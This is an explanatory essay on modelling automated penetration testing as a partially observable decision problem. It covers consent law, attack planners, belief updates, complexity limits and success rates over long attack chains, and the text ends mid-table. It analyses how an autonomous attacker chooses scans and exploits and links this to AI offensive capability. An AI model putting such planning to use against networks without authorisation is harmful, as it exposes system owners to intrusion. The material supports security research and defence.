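# Autonomous penetration testing as decision-making under partial observability, and what it shows about AI offensive cyber capability

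## Penetration testing as a series of decisions under uncertainty

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer network or system, made to find weaknesses before others do. Companies, governments and operators of critical infrastructure hire specialist teams to break in much as a criminal or a foreign state would, then report how they did it. The work is slow and expensive, and qualified testers are scarce, as Simon, Libin and Mees (2025) note in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*. Researchers have therefore tried to automate it, and since the early 2010s many have modelled it mathematically as a sequence of decisions made by a tester who sees only part of the network. A program that can carry out a whole penetration test unaided has most of what it needs to attack the same network without permission, so this research also bears on how capable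 AI systems are as attackers.

### Permission

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *CHECK penetration testing*, defines a penetration test as an attempt to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". A vulnerability scanner automatically lists possible weaknesses, while a penetration test establishes which of them an attacker could really use. It does so within limits of time, resources and skill, according to the US government's standard control on penetration testing, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*.

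Penetration testers use the same techniques as criminals, so consent separates a test from a crime. Section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to gain access that one knows to be unauthorised, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison on indictment. Under section 17, access is unauthorised if the person neither controls access to the program or data nor has consent from someone who does. That section covers anyone who does an act or causes it to be done, so having software carry out the individual steps would not seem to change whose consent is needed. The American offence, in section 1030 of *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, also covers access "without authorization". It applies as well to people who have permission to enter a computer but then take or alter information they had no right to, so an invited tester can still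 violate it.

The law is less clear for researchers who look for flaws without permission. The US Department of Justice announced in May 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The British government announced in May 2026 that a National Security Bill would reform the Computer Misuse Act 1990, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. SC Media UK's *The King's Speech* describes one aim as clearer legal protection for vulnerability research and penetration testing.

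Before a commissioned test, the client and the testers put the permission in writing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this document the *Rules of Engagement*. It sets detailed guidelines and constraints, and gives the team authority to carry out defined activities without asking again each time. The client often cannot consent to everything alone. British government guidance, *Vulnerability and penetration testing* (updated 2024), tells departments to get explicit consent from any supplier whose software the test will touch, and to have the testers agree to stop at once if they disrupt the service. *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008) describes covert tests, in which upper management gives permission but the IT staff are not told, so that the test also measures their response.

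### The stages, and what the tester does not know

Accounts of the procedure divide it into different numbers of steps but agree on the order. The tester first looks for hosts, which are the individual machines on the network. The tester may not yet know how many hosts there are, how the network is divided into subnets, or which traffic the firewalls between subnets allow. If an address doesn't respond, it may be unused, or a firewall may be hiding a machine there.

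The tester next scans each reachable host to identify its operating system and the services it offers to other machines. Some of the evidence from the scan is wrong. Even with an accurate list, the tester doesn't know whether a weakness usually found in one of these programs is present on that host or has already been patched.

The tester then tries to use a weakness to gain a foothold, meaning the first access to a machine inside the target network. The tester does not know whether the attempt will work and, if it fails, often does not know why. The weakness may be absent, the connection may have dropped, or a defence may have blocked the attempt. Simulators tend to make failures easier to diagnose. In the one that Simon and colleagues built, the program receives separate signals for success, a connection error, a permission error and an undefined error, so it has less to work out when an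 attempt fails.

A foothold usually gives the tester only limited rights. Privilege escalation means gaining fuller rights on the same machine. Before trying it, the tester does not know which programs run there with higher rights, or whether the machine holds anything worth the effort. Lateral movement means going from one compromised machine to another, without knowing which neighbour leads towards the target. From each new machine the tester may see hosts that were invisible before, and the procedure starts again from discovery. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, 2018) describes the whole test as this loop of gathering information and attacking, repeated until the tester reaches the target.

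The last stage is the report, in which the tester should explain to the client how severe each weakness is and how easily an attacker could exploit it. The tester still does not know what the test missed. A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, which proves there was a way in. Radack warns that a covert test in particular will not identify every vulnerability.

### From a Markov decision process to a POMDP

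A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of choosing actions in sequence when their outcomes are partly a matter of chance. It consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that gives the probability of arriving in state *s*′ after taking action *a* in state *s*, a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*), and a starting state. The word "Markov" refers to an assumption: given the present state, the past makes no further difference to the future. A rule that picks the next action is a policy. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward,

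E[ *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … ],

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The horizon is the number of steps over which the agent acts and is scored; with a finite horizon the sum stops there. For a penetration test a finite horizon is the natural choice, since the contract ends on some date.

An MDP assumes that the agent sees the state. Someone who sees the full state of a network already knows every host, service and weakness on it, and has no reason to scan anything. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops the assumption. The agent receives observations that depend on the state without revealing it, and the model becomes a tuple ⟨*S*, *A*, *P*, *R*, Ω, *O*, *b*₀, γ⟩. Apart from the discount factor, each part has a counterpart in a test:

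| Part | Meaning | In a penetration test |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | States | The true configuration of every host, how the hosts connect, and the access the tester holds on each |
| *A* | Actions | Scanning, attempting to exploit a weakness, raising privileges, stopping |
| *P* | Transitions | The chance that an action changes the situation, for example that an attempt yields a foothold |
| *R* | Rewards | The value of the machines reached, less the cost of each action in time or risk |
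| Ω | Observations | Everything a tool can report back: scan results, error messages, silence |
| *O* | Observation function | The chance of each report in each true state, including the chance that a scan is wrong |
| *b*₀ | Initial belief | What the tester thinks likely about the network before starting |

Testers already have names for different starting beliefs, *b*₀. In white-box testing, the client gives the tester complete information about the system. In black-box testing, the client gives none, and in grey-box testing, the client gives roughly what an insider would know. Even a black-box tester starts with some belief about the network, because office networks resemble one another.

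The choice of reward may not match the purpose of a penetration test. Simon and colleagues gave their program the goal of gaining full control of two hosts marked as sensitive, which is a common way to score an attacker. An optimal policy under such a reward finds an efficient route to the target and ignores other weaknesses, but a client who pays for a test wants to hear about those too. The policy is therefore a closer model of an intruder than of a conscientious tester.

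### Belief and its revision

In a POMDP the agent cannot choose by the state, which it does not see, so it chooses by its belief: the probabilities it gives to each possible hidden state. After taking action *a* and receiving observation *o*, it replaces the old belief *b* with a new belief *b*′:

*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σₛ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) ÷ Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*)

This is Bayes' rule. The new belief in state *s*′ is proportional to the chance of the observation in *s*′ times the chance of having reached *s*′. The sum calculates the chance of having reached *s*′ by adding up the ways to get there from the states that seemed possible before. Dividing by the overall chance of the observation makes the new probabilities add to one.

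In an invented example of the rule, a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a host has a certain weakness. A scanner reports the weakness 90% of the time when it is there and 20% of the time when it is not. Scanning doesn't change the host, so the update starts from the old belief. If the report is positive, the weights are 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for "weak" and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for "sound", and the belief in the weakness rises to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%. If the report is negative, it falls to about 5%.

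Multiplying the probabilities from five runs of the same scan would be a mistake, because it assumes that the errors are independent. If a firewall causes one scan to return a wrong result, repeat scans will probably be wrong in the same way. Including the firewall's behaviour in the state fixes this but makes the model larger.

If the model of the environment is correct, the belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, contains everything from the history of actions and observations that matters for the next choice. A policy can therefore use either the belief or the history itself. Few practical systems compute beliefs exactly. Language-model agents keep a running text of what they have done and read, and they choose actions from that history without writing down the probabilities.

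### What a scan is worth

A scan takes time and may alert someone, and by itself it captures nothing. Its value lies in the choices that follow. Write *Q*(*b*, *a*) for the expected total reward of taking action *a* under belief *b* and acting as well as possible afterwards. The value of an observation, before subtracting its cost, is then

E[ max *Q*(*b*′, *a*) ] − max *Q*(*b*, *a*),

with each maximum taken over the available actions: the average result of choosing after seeing the observation, less the result of choosing without it. If the same action is best whatever the observation turns out to be, the two terms are equal and the information is worth nothing.

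Suppose, in the example above, that access to the host has a reward of 10, each attempt has a penalty of 4, and an attempt always works if the weakness exists. Without a scan, an attempt has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1, so the tester leaves the host alone and gets 0. With a scan, the tester attacks only after a positive report and expects 0.27 × 10 − 0.41 × 4 = 1.06, so the scan is worth making if its own penalty is less than 1.06. If the penalty for an attempt falls to 0.2, an attempt is worth making even after a negative report, when the probability of the weakness is 5%. The tester will then attack whatever the scanner reports, so a scan of the same accuracy has no value.

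A scan may change a choice the tester makes much later, on another machine. If an organisation sets up all its hosts from one template, examining the first carefully tells the tester something about the others. A POMDP policy accounts for such effects without a separate instruction to explore, because it scans only where scanning raises the expected total reward. *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2012) models attack planning as a POMDP for this reason. Its model makes scanning part of the attack, whereas earlier planners needed extensive scanning beforehand.

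### Three sources of uncertainty

Hidden configuration creates uncertainty about facts that are already settled but unknown to the tester, such as whether a host has a particular weakness. Unreliable actions add a second kind of uncertainty, because an attempt can fail by chance even when the tester knows the configuration perfectly.

Uncertainty about a host's configuration and randomness in an attack's outcome can give the same odds on a first try. An attack that always works on half of all hosts and never on the others has a 50% chance at the first attempt, and so does an attack that works half the time on any host. After one failure, the chance of success on the same host is zero for the first attack and still 50% for the second. Over ten attempts on the same host, the chance of at least one success is 50% for the first and 99.9% for the second. Schwartz describes a line of work that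 drops the hidden configuration and puts all the uncertainty into the success probability of each action. The resulting MDP is much easier to compute, but it treats every target machine as the same, so nothing learned about a host can lead to an attack better suited to it. Where real failures come mostly from hidden facts, such a model will overestimate the value of repeating an attack and underestimate the value of gathering information.

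Defenders can also change the network during an attack. Staff may notice the intrusion, disconnect a machine, fix a weakness or revoke a password, making the attacker's earlier beliefs wrong. Many authorised tests deliberately exclude these reactions. The British guidance suggests marking the testers' addresses as trusted so that nobody mistakes them for real attackers, unless the test is meant to assess how the organisation reacts. Many simulators leave defenders out too. Simon and colleagues generate a new network for every run, which is a demanding test of how well a policy copes with hidden configuration. Within a run, though, only four facts about a host can change (whether the attacker has discovered it, can reach it and has compromised it, and with what level of access), and a defender causes none of these changes. A POMDP can model a defender who reacts with fixed probabilities if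 its state includes what the defender has noticed. Modelling a defender who studies the attacker and adapts requires game theory, because that defender is a second decision-maker.

### Kinds of evidence

A POMDP defines what an ideal attacker would do with given knowledge. There are several kinds of evidence about how close real systems come to that ideal.

- Theory can show what the best policy would be under stated assumptions, and how much computation it takes to find.
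- Simulation, in an abstract software model of a network, can show whether a program learns good choices when trials are cheap and the modeller has fixed the rules.
- Laboratory tests, which set an agent self-contained tasks on real software, can show whether it has particular skills.
- Whole-network tests, on isolated practice networks known as cyber ranges, can show whether an agent can join those skills into a long attack that runs from a foothold to a target.
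- Live tests, on working networks with the owner's consent, can show whether the ability survives configurations that nobody arranged for the experiment.
- Incident reports can show that real attackers have used AI and what they achieved with it, though seldom how many similar attempts failed.
- Trend estimates can show how fast ability is growing, often through a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, and is unrelated to the horizon of a POMDP.

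## Formal models of an attacker who cannot see the network

Researchers first automated attack planning by assuming that the tester already knew the whole network. They used classical planning, a branch of AI in which a program receives a complete description of a starting situation, a goal, and a list of actions whose effects are certain. The program then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. According to *Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015), Core Security has used this method commercially since 2010 in a tool that tests clients' networks. Hoffmann advised the company on it.

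### Planning with full knowledge

Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte first presented the company's model in 2010 and describe it in *Attack Planning in the Real World* (2013). Most of the model's actions represent exploits, which are ready-made programs that each take advantage of one known weakness. An exploit's preconditions are that the attacker already controls a machine that connects to the target and that the target runs a particular operating system and service. Its main effect is to give the attacker control of the target. Each exploit adds its average running time to a total, and the planner looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the chosen machine with a low total.

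The tool had almost 300 suitable exploits in 2010. Each needed a separate version for every operating system it worked on, so the planner chose among about 1,800 actions. Earlier researchers had drawn attack graphs, which map every combination of steps open to an attacker, but most of their algorithms could only handle networks of fewer than 20 hosts. The planner explores only part of that map, and in simulation it found an attack on a network of 480 hosts in 25 seconds.

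The problem is much simpler when the attacker has full knowledge of the network. Hoffmann points out that, with a single target, the task is the same as finding the shortest path through a graph whose nodes are hosts and whose edges are exploits. Dijkstra's 1959 algorithm solves that exactly.

Lucangeli Obes and colleagues assume that the tool already has a list of the hosts, their operating systems and their services, and they leave incomplete knowledge to future work. In commercial use, the tool therefore scans the whole network before it plans. It then picks the most plausible configuration for each machine and gives that to the planner as fact. The company also has statistics on how often each exploit works, but the tool adds them to the cost of the action, so the planner treats an unreliable exploit like a slow one.

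### The over-optimistic attacker

Scanning everything takes time and creates network traffic, and some uncertainty remains because scans are imperfect. In *Partially Observable Contingent Planning for Penetration Testing*, Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues (2017) raise the more basic objection that a planner with full knowledge is an over-optimistic model of an attacker. It goes straight to the one vulnerable host deep in the network, whereas an outsider would spend time on hosts that turn out not to be vulnerable. The planned attack may therefore take much less effort than a real one and may depend on weaknesses that real attackers are unlikely to find.

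Customers use the tool mainly to direct the attention of their security staff, who cannot check everything in a large system, and Hoffmann notes that inaccurate hints waste their time. A defender could sensibly prepare for a well-informed attacker, such as a former employee, but the plan is not a true worst case because it relies on a guess about each machine. If a guess is wrong, a step fails, and a fixed sequence doesn't include what to do next. The planner may also miss an attack that would work on the real configuration.

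*An Algorithm to Find Optimal Attack Paths in Nondeterministic Scenarios* (Sarraute, Richarte and Lucángeli Obes, 2013) took a first step away from deterministic models by giving each exploit a probability of success, which produces the kind of MDP described earlier. Hoffmann suggests allowing each exploit only once per host, so that the attacker can't keep repeating a hopeless attack. Even then, the failure of one exploit doesn't change the estimated probability of success for another that depends on the same condition.

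### The model of Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann

Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013), in *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?*, treat the uncertainty as a lack of knowledge about each machine. They presented this POMDP at a workshop in 2011, and a fuller version, *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, followed in 2012. They argue that even a tool working for the network's owner lacks some knowledge, because the owner can track which machines exist and how they connect, but individual users decide what runs on each machine and change it between tests.

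A state in the model records whether the attacker controls each machine, can reach it, or cannot reach it yet. For machines the attacker doesn't control, it also records the relevant software: programs that an exploit might attack, programs that give clues about those targets, and whether anything has crashed. An extra state means the attacker has given up. The attacker can scan, try an exploit, or stop. The attacker sees whether an exploit worked. A few exploits can crash the machine when they fail.

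The true configuration fully determines the result of every action. The transition and observation functions therefore contain only zeros and ones, and all the probabilities are in the initial belief *b*₀. A scan can be vague, since two versions of an operating system may give the same reply, but it is never wrong by chance. For a scan, Bayes' rule then reduces to crossing out states and rescaling the rest:

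*b*′(*s*) = *b*(*s*) ÷ (total belief in all states that give observation *o*), if *s* gives *o*; otherwise *b*′(*s*) = 0.

Sarraute and colleagues illustrate this with a machine with eight possible configurations, each with a probability of 1/8. If a scan finds a certain service port open, two configurations are ruled out and the other six rise to 1/6 each. If the port is closed, only those two remain, at 1/2 each. If an exploit that works in exactly one of the eight configurations fails, the other seven remain, at 1/7 each. Repeating an action on the same target would rule out nothing more, so an optimal policy never does it.

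The reward for an action has three parts:

*r* = *r*ₑ + *r*ₜ + *r*_d

Here *r*ₑ is the value of the machine if an exploit succeeds and zero otherwise, *r*ₜ is a penalty for the time the action takes, and *r*_d is a penalty for the risk of detection. Stopping has a reward of zero. In the larger test network, two machines are worth 9,000 and 5,000, a port scan or an exploit carries a penalty of 10, and identifying an operating system carries a penalty of 50. These figures are based on the company's practical experience. Documentation and records can show how long an action takes, but a person has to decide how much a machine is worth compared with an hour of work or a raised alarm.

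### Where the initial belief comes from

Companies repeat penetration tests, so the model starts from the previous one. It assumes that the tool knew every configuration exactly at the end of the last test, and that *T* days have passed since then. Each day, a program may stay at its current version, move to the next version or jump to the latest. If *v*(0) lists the probabilities of the versions at the last test and the matrix *U* holds the daily chances of moving between them, the belief today is

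*v*(*T*) = *U* × *U* × … × *U* × *v*(0), with *U* applied *T* times.

As an invented example, suppose that a protection mechanism was off at the last test, that each day there is a 4% chance that somebody switches it on, and that nobody ever switches it off. The chance that it is still off after 30 days is 0.96³⁰, or about 29%. When a program has many versions, uncertainty about which one a machine runs grows at first, because more versions become possible, and later shrinks, because most machines end up with the latest version.

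The daily probabilities are hand estimates, and the paper describes its model of updates as simplistic. The 2012 version requires programs on the same machine to have compatible versions, but machines still change independently of one another. The attacker therefore learns nothing about the others by examining one, even in an office that updates them all on the same night. Hoffmann later called the question of how to obtain *b*₀ "still wide open".

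### One machine and two exploits

Sarraute and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. The attacker already controls one machine and is considering attacking another in the same subnet. Exploit A needs one program and exploit B needs another. Each program may be absent, present but not vulnerable, or present and vulnerable, and a protection mechanism blocks both exploits if it is on. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 configurations, plus one state in which the attacker controls the second machine and one in which the attacker has stopped. Success earns a reward of 100, and each scan or exploit attempt deducts 10. At the last test, 30 days ago, both programs were vulnerable and the protection was off. There is now a more than 70% chance that the protection is on.

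Suppose that a scan has found the program that A needs. Before the attacker has tried A, exploit B has about a 20% chance of success, so its expected value is

0.20 × 100 − 10 = +10.

If the attacker tries A and it fails, B's chance falls to about 5%, and its expected value becomes

0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5.

The best policy is now to stop, or to switch to an attack that the protection doesn't block, if the attacker has one.

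A single failure matters so much because when A fails, B is also much less likely to work. In an invented example of 100 machines like this one, A works on 20, B works on 20, and both work on 16. If A fails, the machine must be one of the other 80, and B works on only 4 of those, or 5%. An attacker with separate, fixed success probabilities would still believe that B had a 20% chance, so it would try B and lose 5 on average each time.

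The attacker should try an exploit when its chance of success is greater than its cost divided by the reward, which is 10% here. If the machine were worth 300, trying B at 5% would have an expected value of +5, and the attacker should continue. Giving up can therefore be optimal in this model, but when it becomes optimal depends on the costs and rewards somebody chose.

The same calculation determines when to scan. An attacker who starts with exploit A should check only for the program that A needs, because a scan for B's program may never affect a decision. In another example, from the 2011 workshop paper, the attacker has four exploits, and the two most promising need the same port to be open. Under the policy, the attacker checks that port first. If it is open, the attacker tries an exploit immediately, without identifying the operating system, because one system is already more likely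 than the others and being sure isn't worth the extra time. If both exploits fail, the attacker checks the next port. An attacker following the older procedure would have scanned all the common ports and identified the operating system before trying any exploit.

These examples show that the policy is better inside the model. Sarraute and colleagues had not compared it with the company's existing method of scanning everything and then planning, and they called its relative cost-effectiveness an important open question. Skipping scans could plausibly save a lot where scans are slow or noisy, but may save very little where they are fast and quiet.

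### What the model takes for granted

The attacker in this POMDP knows the layout of the network, including every host, connection and firewall rule. That suits a tool run by the network's owner, but an outsider has to discover the layout. The model could in principle include the layout in the hidden state, but Hoffmann advises against it because probabilities over whole layouts are hard to specify and compute with.

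Assuming that outcomes are deterministic does less harm. An exploit's outcome can depend on what a machine is doing at that moment, but Hoffmann considers such cases infrequent.

The model also cannot directly represent privilege escalation. A modeller can work around this by including a machine twice, once with limited rights and once with full rights, so that escalation becomes a move from one copy to the other. Stolen passwords can be modelled as extra connections that no firewall blocks, but only if the modeller knows beforehand which machine holds the passwords for which others. A real attacker usually learns this during the attack.

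The model represents defenders only as a penalty for the risk of detection. Sarraute and colleagues give this as one reason for the question mark in their title, since an administrator who responds to the attack turns the problem into a game between two sides. Another reason is that the software people use keeps changing, so an ideal attacker would have to keep learning the probabilities that the model treats as given. Whole networks also required too much computation, so they solved exact POMDPs only for single machines and combined the results.

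Researchers still use the same basic definition. *NASimJax* (2026), a simulator, extends it with a context that is sampled for each run and can change the starting state, the effects of actions and the rewards.

### Hoffmann's classification

In 2015, Hoffmann classified the existing models along two dimensions. The first is what the attacker is uncertain about: nothing, the outcomes of actions, or the hidden state. The second is how much actions can affect one another. In the simplest models, each action is a hop from one host to the next. In others, an attacker can combine several assets, such as passwords and access rights, but never loses one. The most general models allow actions with any effect, including harmful ones.

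| Uncertainty | Actions are hops between hosts | Attackers collect assets and never lose them | Actions can have any effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shortest route (Core Security's model) | Simplified classical planning (many attack graphs) | Full classical planning |
| In the outcomes of actions | Canadian Hacker Problem | Attack-asset MDP | General MDP |
| In the hidden state | Partially observable Canadian Hacker Problem | Attack-asset POMDP | General POMDP (the 2012 model, since exploits can crash machines) |

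The Canadian Hacker Problem takes its name from the Canadian Traveller Problem, a puzzle about crossing a country where some roads may be blocked. The traveller discovers a blocked road on reaching it and has to find another way. A hacker learns that a route is blocked when an exploit fails, but doesn't have to backtrack, because every machine captured so far can still be used as a starting point.

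Hoffmann aims to "realistically simulate a human hacker", a more ambitious goal than finding efficient attacks. People at Core Security had said that an ideal tool would find the attacks a real attacker would attempt. Hoffmann acknowledges that a full simulation might have to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to be mistaken for a human, because attackers write deceptive messages to employees. Guessing passwords also requires common sense about how people choose them.

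An optimal POMDP policy doesn't simulate a human attacker, because real attackers have habits, make mistakes and want different things. Hoffmann proposes describing types of attackers by their budgets. The model would then look for the policy most likely to reach the target before the budget runs out. This would avoid having to put a value on each machine, but it would change the advice in the example above. Unspent budget has no value under this rule, so an attacker with enough left for another attempt would try exploit B at 5% rather than stop. Giving up early is rational for an attacker who counts the cost of each attempt, such as a criminal with many other targets, but less clearly so for a state that wants access to one particular network.

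### Contingent planning

Contingent planning lies between models that assume full knowledge and full POMDPs. It includes the hidden configuration and the scans, but not probabilities or rewards. Shmaryahu, Hoffmann and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably supply the probabilities a POMDP needs, even for something as basic as which operating system each machine runs. A later version, *Simulated Penetration Testing as Contingent Planning* (Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues, 2018), adds that people find it very hard to assign numbers to the importance of machines, and that different numbers can change the result unpredictably.

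In this approach, the attacker's belief is a set of possible configurations. The attacker may know that a host runs one of three operating systems, but not which is most likely. Each observation removes the configurations that contradict it. The plan is a tree that branches after every observation, so it already contains a response to each failure, whereas a classical plan has only one branch.

Normally, every branch of a contingent plan must reach the goal. That is too strict for a penetration test, because some of the possible networks have no path to the target. A standard planner would report that no plan exists, even if the attacker could succeed on most of the others. Allowing the attacker to give up with a penalty would solve this, but someone would have to set the penalty. Shmaryahu and colleagues instead let the attacker give up only once it can prove that the target is out of reach,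 for example when failed exploits have ruled out every path to it. They prove that this is equivalent to requiring success on exactly those networks where success is possible. The proof assumes that the attacker's actions never make a reachable target unreachable.

The resulting attacker is very persistent. In the example with two exploits, it would always try B after A failed, whether B's chance of working was 5% or one in a million, because B would work in at least one possible configuration. A contingent plan therefore shows what a determined attacker could reach, but gives little indication of when an attacker would give up.

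The researchers tried the method on data from two organisations' networks. They scanned each network from outside and from inside every subnet, and kept only the hosts with serious weaknesses. They then added false possibilities so that the simulated attacker would not know which operating system or software each host had. For the first organisation, with 35 hosts, the planner produced a complete plan in 116 seconds. An equivalent POMDP would have had about 2⁸⁷⁵⁰ states. The planner also produced a plan for the second organisation, with 95 hosts. Using real networks was an advance on earlier planning papers, which had relied on artificial ones. But nobody carried out the attacks, and scanners can report weaknesses that do not exist.

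To find out how much the missing probabilities matter, Shmaryahu and colleagues also built networks of two or three machines from the same data. In the five cases that a POMDP solver could handle, the contingent plan earned between 80% and 93% of the POMDP policy's expected reward. A version that chose actions at random earned about a fifth in one case and made a small loss in the other four. On this evidence, an attacker can earn most of the reward without knowing the probabilities, by keeping track of what is possible and trying actions in a sensible order. However, the networks were very small, and the researchers chose the rewards themselves and called them the weakest part of their model.

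### The fixed list of actions

In all of these models, the attacker can choose only actions, and consider only configurations, that somebody specified beforehand. Observations cannot add a missing configuration, because under Bayes' rule a configuration that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, and a contingent planner can only remove possibilities from its set. Such an attacker can find an unexpected combination of known weaknesses, but it cannot discover a new weakness.

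This restriction is reasonable for a commercial tool with a fixed stock of exploits. A scan can reveal only whether each weakness on the list seems to be present, and if none is, the tool has nothing to try. In 2018, Miller, Alford and colleagues at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, argued in *Automated Adversary Emulation* that real intrusions are different. They had built a system that imitates attackers who are already inside a network. Such attackers increasingly misuse ordinary operating-system functions and need fewer exploits. For instance, they may collect login details stored on a captured machine. An exploit either works or fails, so a planner can prepare for both outcomes. The possible results of collecting login details are much harder to list, because the attacker doesn't know which accounts exist. Miller and colleagues call this unbounded uncertainty.

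Miller and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to alternate between planning and acting. Their system plans a few steps ahead, carries out only the first, adds any newly discovered hosts or accounts to its knowledge, and plans again. This gives up the guarantee of an optimal policy, since no one can compute the best response to things that the model doesn't yet contain. They report that the system took full control of laboratory networks, but they had not run rigorous trials. The system still relied on a list of techniques that people had written and users could extend, but it could apply those techniques to objects it had not known about at the start.

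Planners' reliance on fixed lists of actions has continued to draw criticism. *From Sands to Mansions* (2024) criticises much of the earlier planning work for using actions that are too abstract or too few to reflect real attacks. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) retains a classical planner to keep the plan coherent, but uses a large language model to work out the effects of actions during the test, so nobody has to specify every effect in advance.

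## Why exact planning does not scale, and what long chains do to success rates

The example with two exploits had 18 possible configurations for the target machine, few enough to solve exactly. Two machines of that kind have 18 × 18 = 324 joint configurations, and ten have 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion. Storing a single belief about ten machines as a plain list, at eight bytes per probability, would take about 29 terabytes. For a hundred machines, the number of configurations has 126 digits. These counts don't include which machines the attacker already controls.

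Storing the belief more compactly solves part of the problem. In the 2012 model by Sarraute and colleagues, machines change independently of one another, and each action gives information about only one of them. The attacker can therefore keep a separate list of 18 probabilities for each of the ten machines, 180 numbers in all, without losing any information. This shortcut fails if the machines resemble one another. It also doesn't help the attacker choose what to do, because the value of breaking into one machine depends on which others it gives access to.

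The number of possible plans grows even faster than the number of states. In the two-exploit example, the attacker has five actions: two scans, two exploits and stopping. A plan has to include a response to each result, so if every action can have two results, a four-step plan contains up to 15 decisions. There are 5¹⁵, or about 31 billion, ways to make them. A ten-step plan contains up to 1,023 decisions, so there are about 10⁷¹⁵ possible plans for a single machine. Most of these are pointless, for instance because they repeat a scan, and a good solver never examines them. But ruling out nearly all the possible plans becomes harder as the horizon gets longer.

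### What the complexity theorems cover

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the size of the input. A program can solve any problem in the class P in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For problems in NP, a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, although finding one may take much longer. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

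Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best policy is P-complete when the agent sees the state. When the agent sees only part of the state and the horizon is finite, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and so even less likely than NP-complete problems to have a polynomial-time solution. They also found that there is most likely no efficient way to carry out an optimal policy one move at a time, even if the agent can prepare for as long as it likes. Years of training would therefore not, in general, give an attacker a quick rule for acting optimally.

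Computer scientists proved in 1999 that the problem is undecidable over an infinite horizon. No algorithm can determine, for every such POMDP, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold, and the corresponding approximation problems are also undecidable. This result matters little for penetration tests, because they have an end date. It also doesn't apply to the 2012 model, where an optimal policy never repeats an action on the same target, so the number of plans worth considering is finite, though enormous.

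The 2012 model also belongs to an easier special case, because the true configuration fully determines the result of every action. *POMDP*, a set of lecture slides from Tel Aviv University, lists deterministic problems with a polynomial horizon as NP-complete. Under a given plan, each configuration leads to exactly one sequence of results, so a plan never needs more branches than there are configurations. But this classification measures a problem's size by its number of states, which is already in the trillions for ten machines.

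A description of a network is far shorter than a list of its states because it names only the machines and the programs each might run, not every combination. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* shows that for some problems described this compactly, no polynomial-time method can find the optimal policy. An attacker could settle for the best plan among those short enough to write down. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places that problem in a lower complexity class than PSPACE, but one that still contains all of NP.

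These are all worst-case results about optimal or guaranteed solutions. They imply that any method will be slow on some POMDPs (most of the results assume standard conjectures), but they do not show whether office networks are among them.

### Splitting a network into single machines

Sarraute and colleagues solved POMDPs only for single machines, so they needed a way to combine the results into an attack on a whole network. Their method relies on the usual division of networks into groups of connected machines, with firewalls between the groups. Where one group is the only way into some part of the network, the method first calculates the value of attacking that part, then adds it to the reward for entering the group, without losing accuracy. In an invented example, a machine has no value in itself but leads to attacks worth 3,000. If each attempt to break in subtracts 10 from the total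 reward, trying is worthwhile at any chance of success above a third of one per cent.

Other steps are approximate. Where several groups share a firewall and offer alternative routes, the method values each route separately, although two attacks might share some of the work. Within a group, it commits to one machine as the way in, whereas a better attacker might try the most promising exploit on every machine before trying anything else. Both simplifications can make the estimated value of an attack too low, but never too high.

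To measure the loss, Sarraute and colleagues compared the method with a single POMDP for the whole network, using networks of up to six machines. The method's reward was 1.96% lower than the full POMDP's on average and 14.1% lower in the worst case. The average loss increased with the number of machines and reached 4.37% at six. With about 100 machines and 100 exploits, the method took less than 37 seconds on a computer with 3 gigabytes of memory.

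The speed is therefore well established for this kind of network, but the quality of the attacks is known only for very small networks, because nobody could compute the optimum for 100 machines. The layout also made the problem easier, since only one cluster offered alternative routes and it contained just three groups of machines. The time needed to list the routes grows exponentially with the size of such a cluster, so a densely interconnected network could be much harder. Six years later, Schwartz still judged that the POMDP approach works well against a single host but scales badly, which was one reason for turning to reinforcement learning.

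### Multiplying chances along a chain

An attacker with a good plan can still fail while carrying it out, and a long attack has many steps that can fail. Suppose an attack has *n* necessary steps, each succeeds independently with probability *p*, and any failure ends the attack. The whole attack then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. One simulated attack that researchers use to test language models has 32 steps. Under these assumptions, an attack of that length would succeed 19% of the time if *p* were 95%, and 72% of the time if *p* were 99%.

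Recovery from failed steps changes these figures more than anything else. If the attacker notices every failure and can retry the step once with the same chance of success, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. All 32 steps then succeed 92% of the time.

| Chance per step | 10 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, no recovery | 60% | 19% | 0.6% |
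| 95%, half of failures noticed and retried once | 77% | 43% | 7% |
| 95%, all failures noticed and retried once | 98% | 92% | 78% |
| 99%, no recovery | 90% | 72% | 37% |

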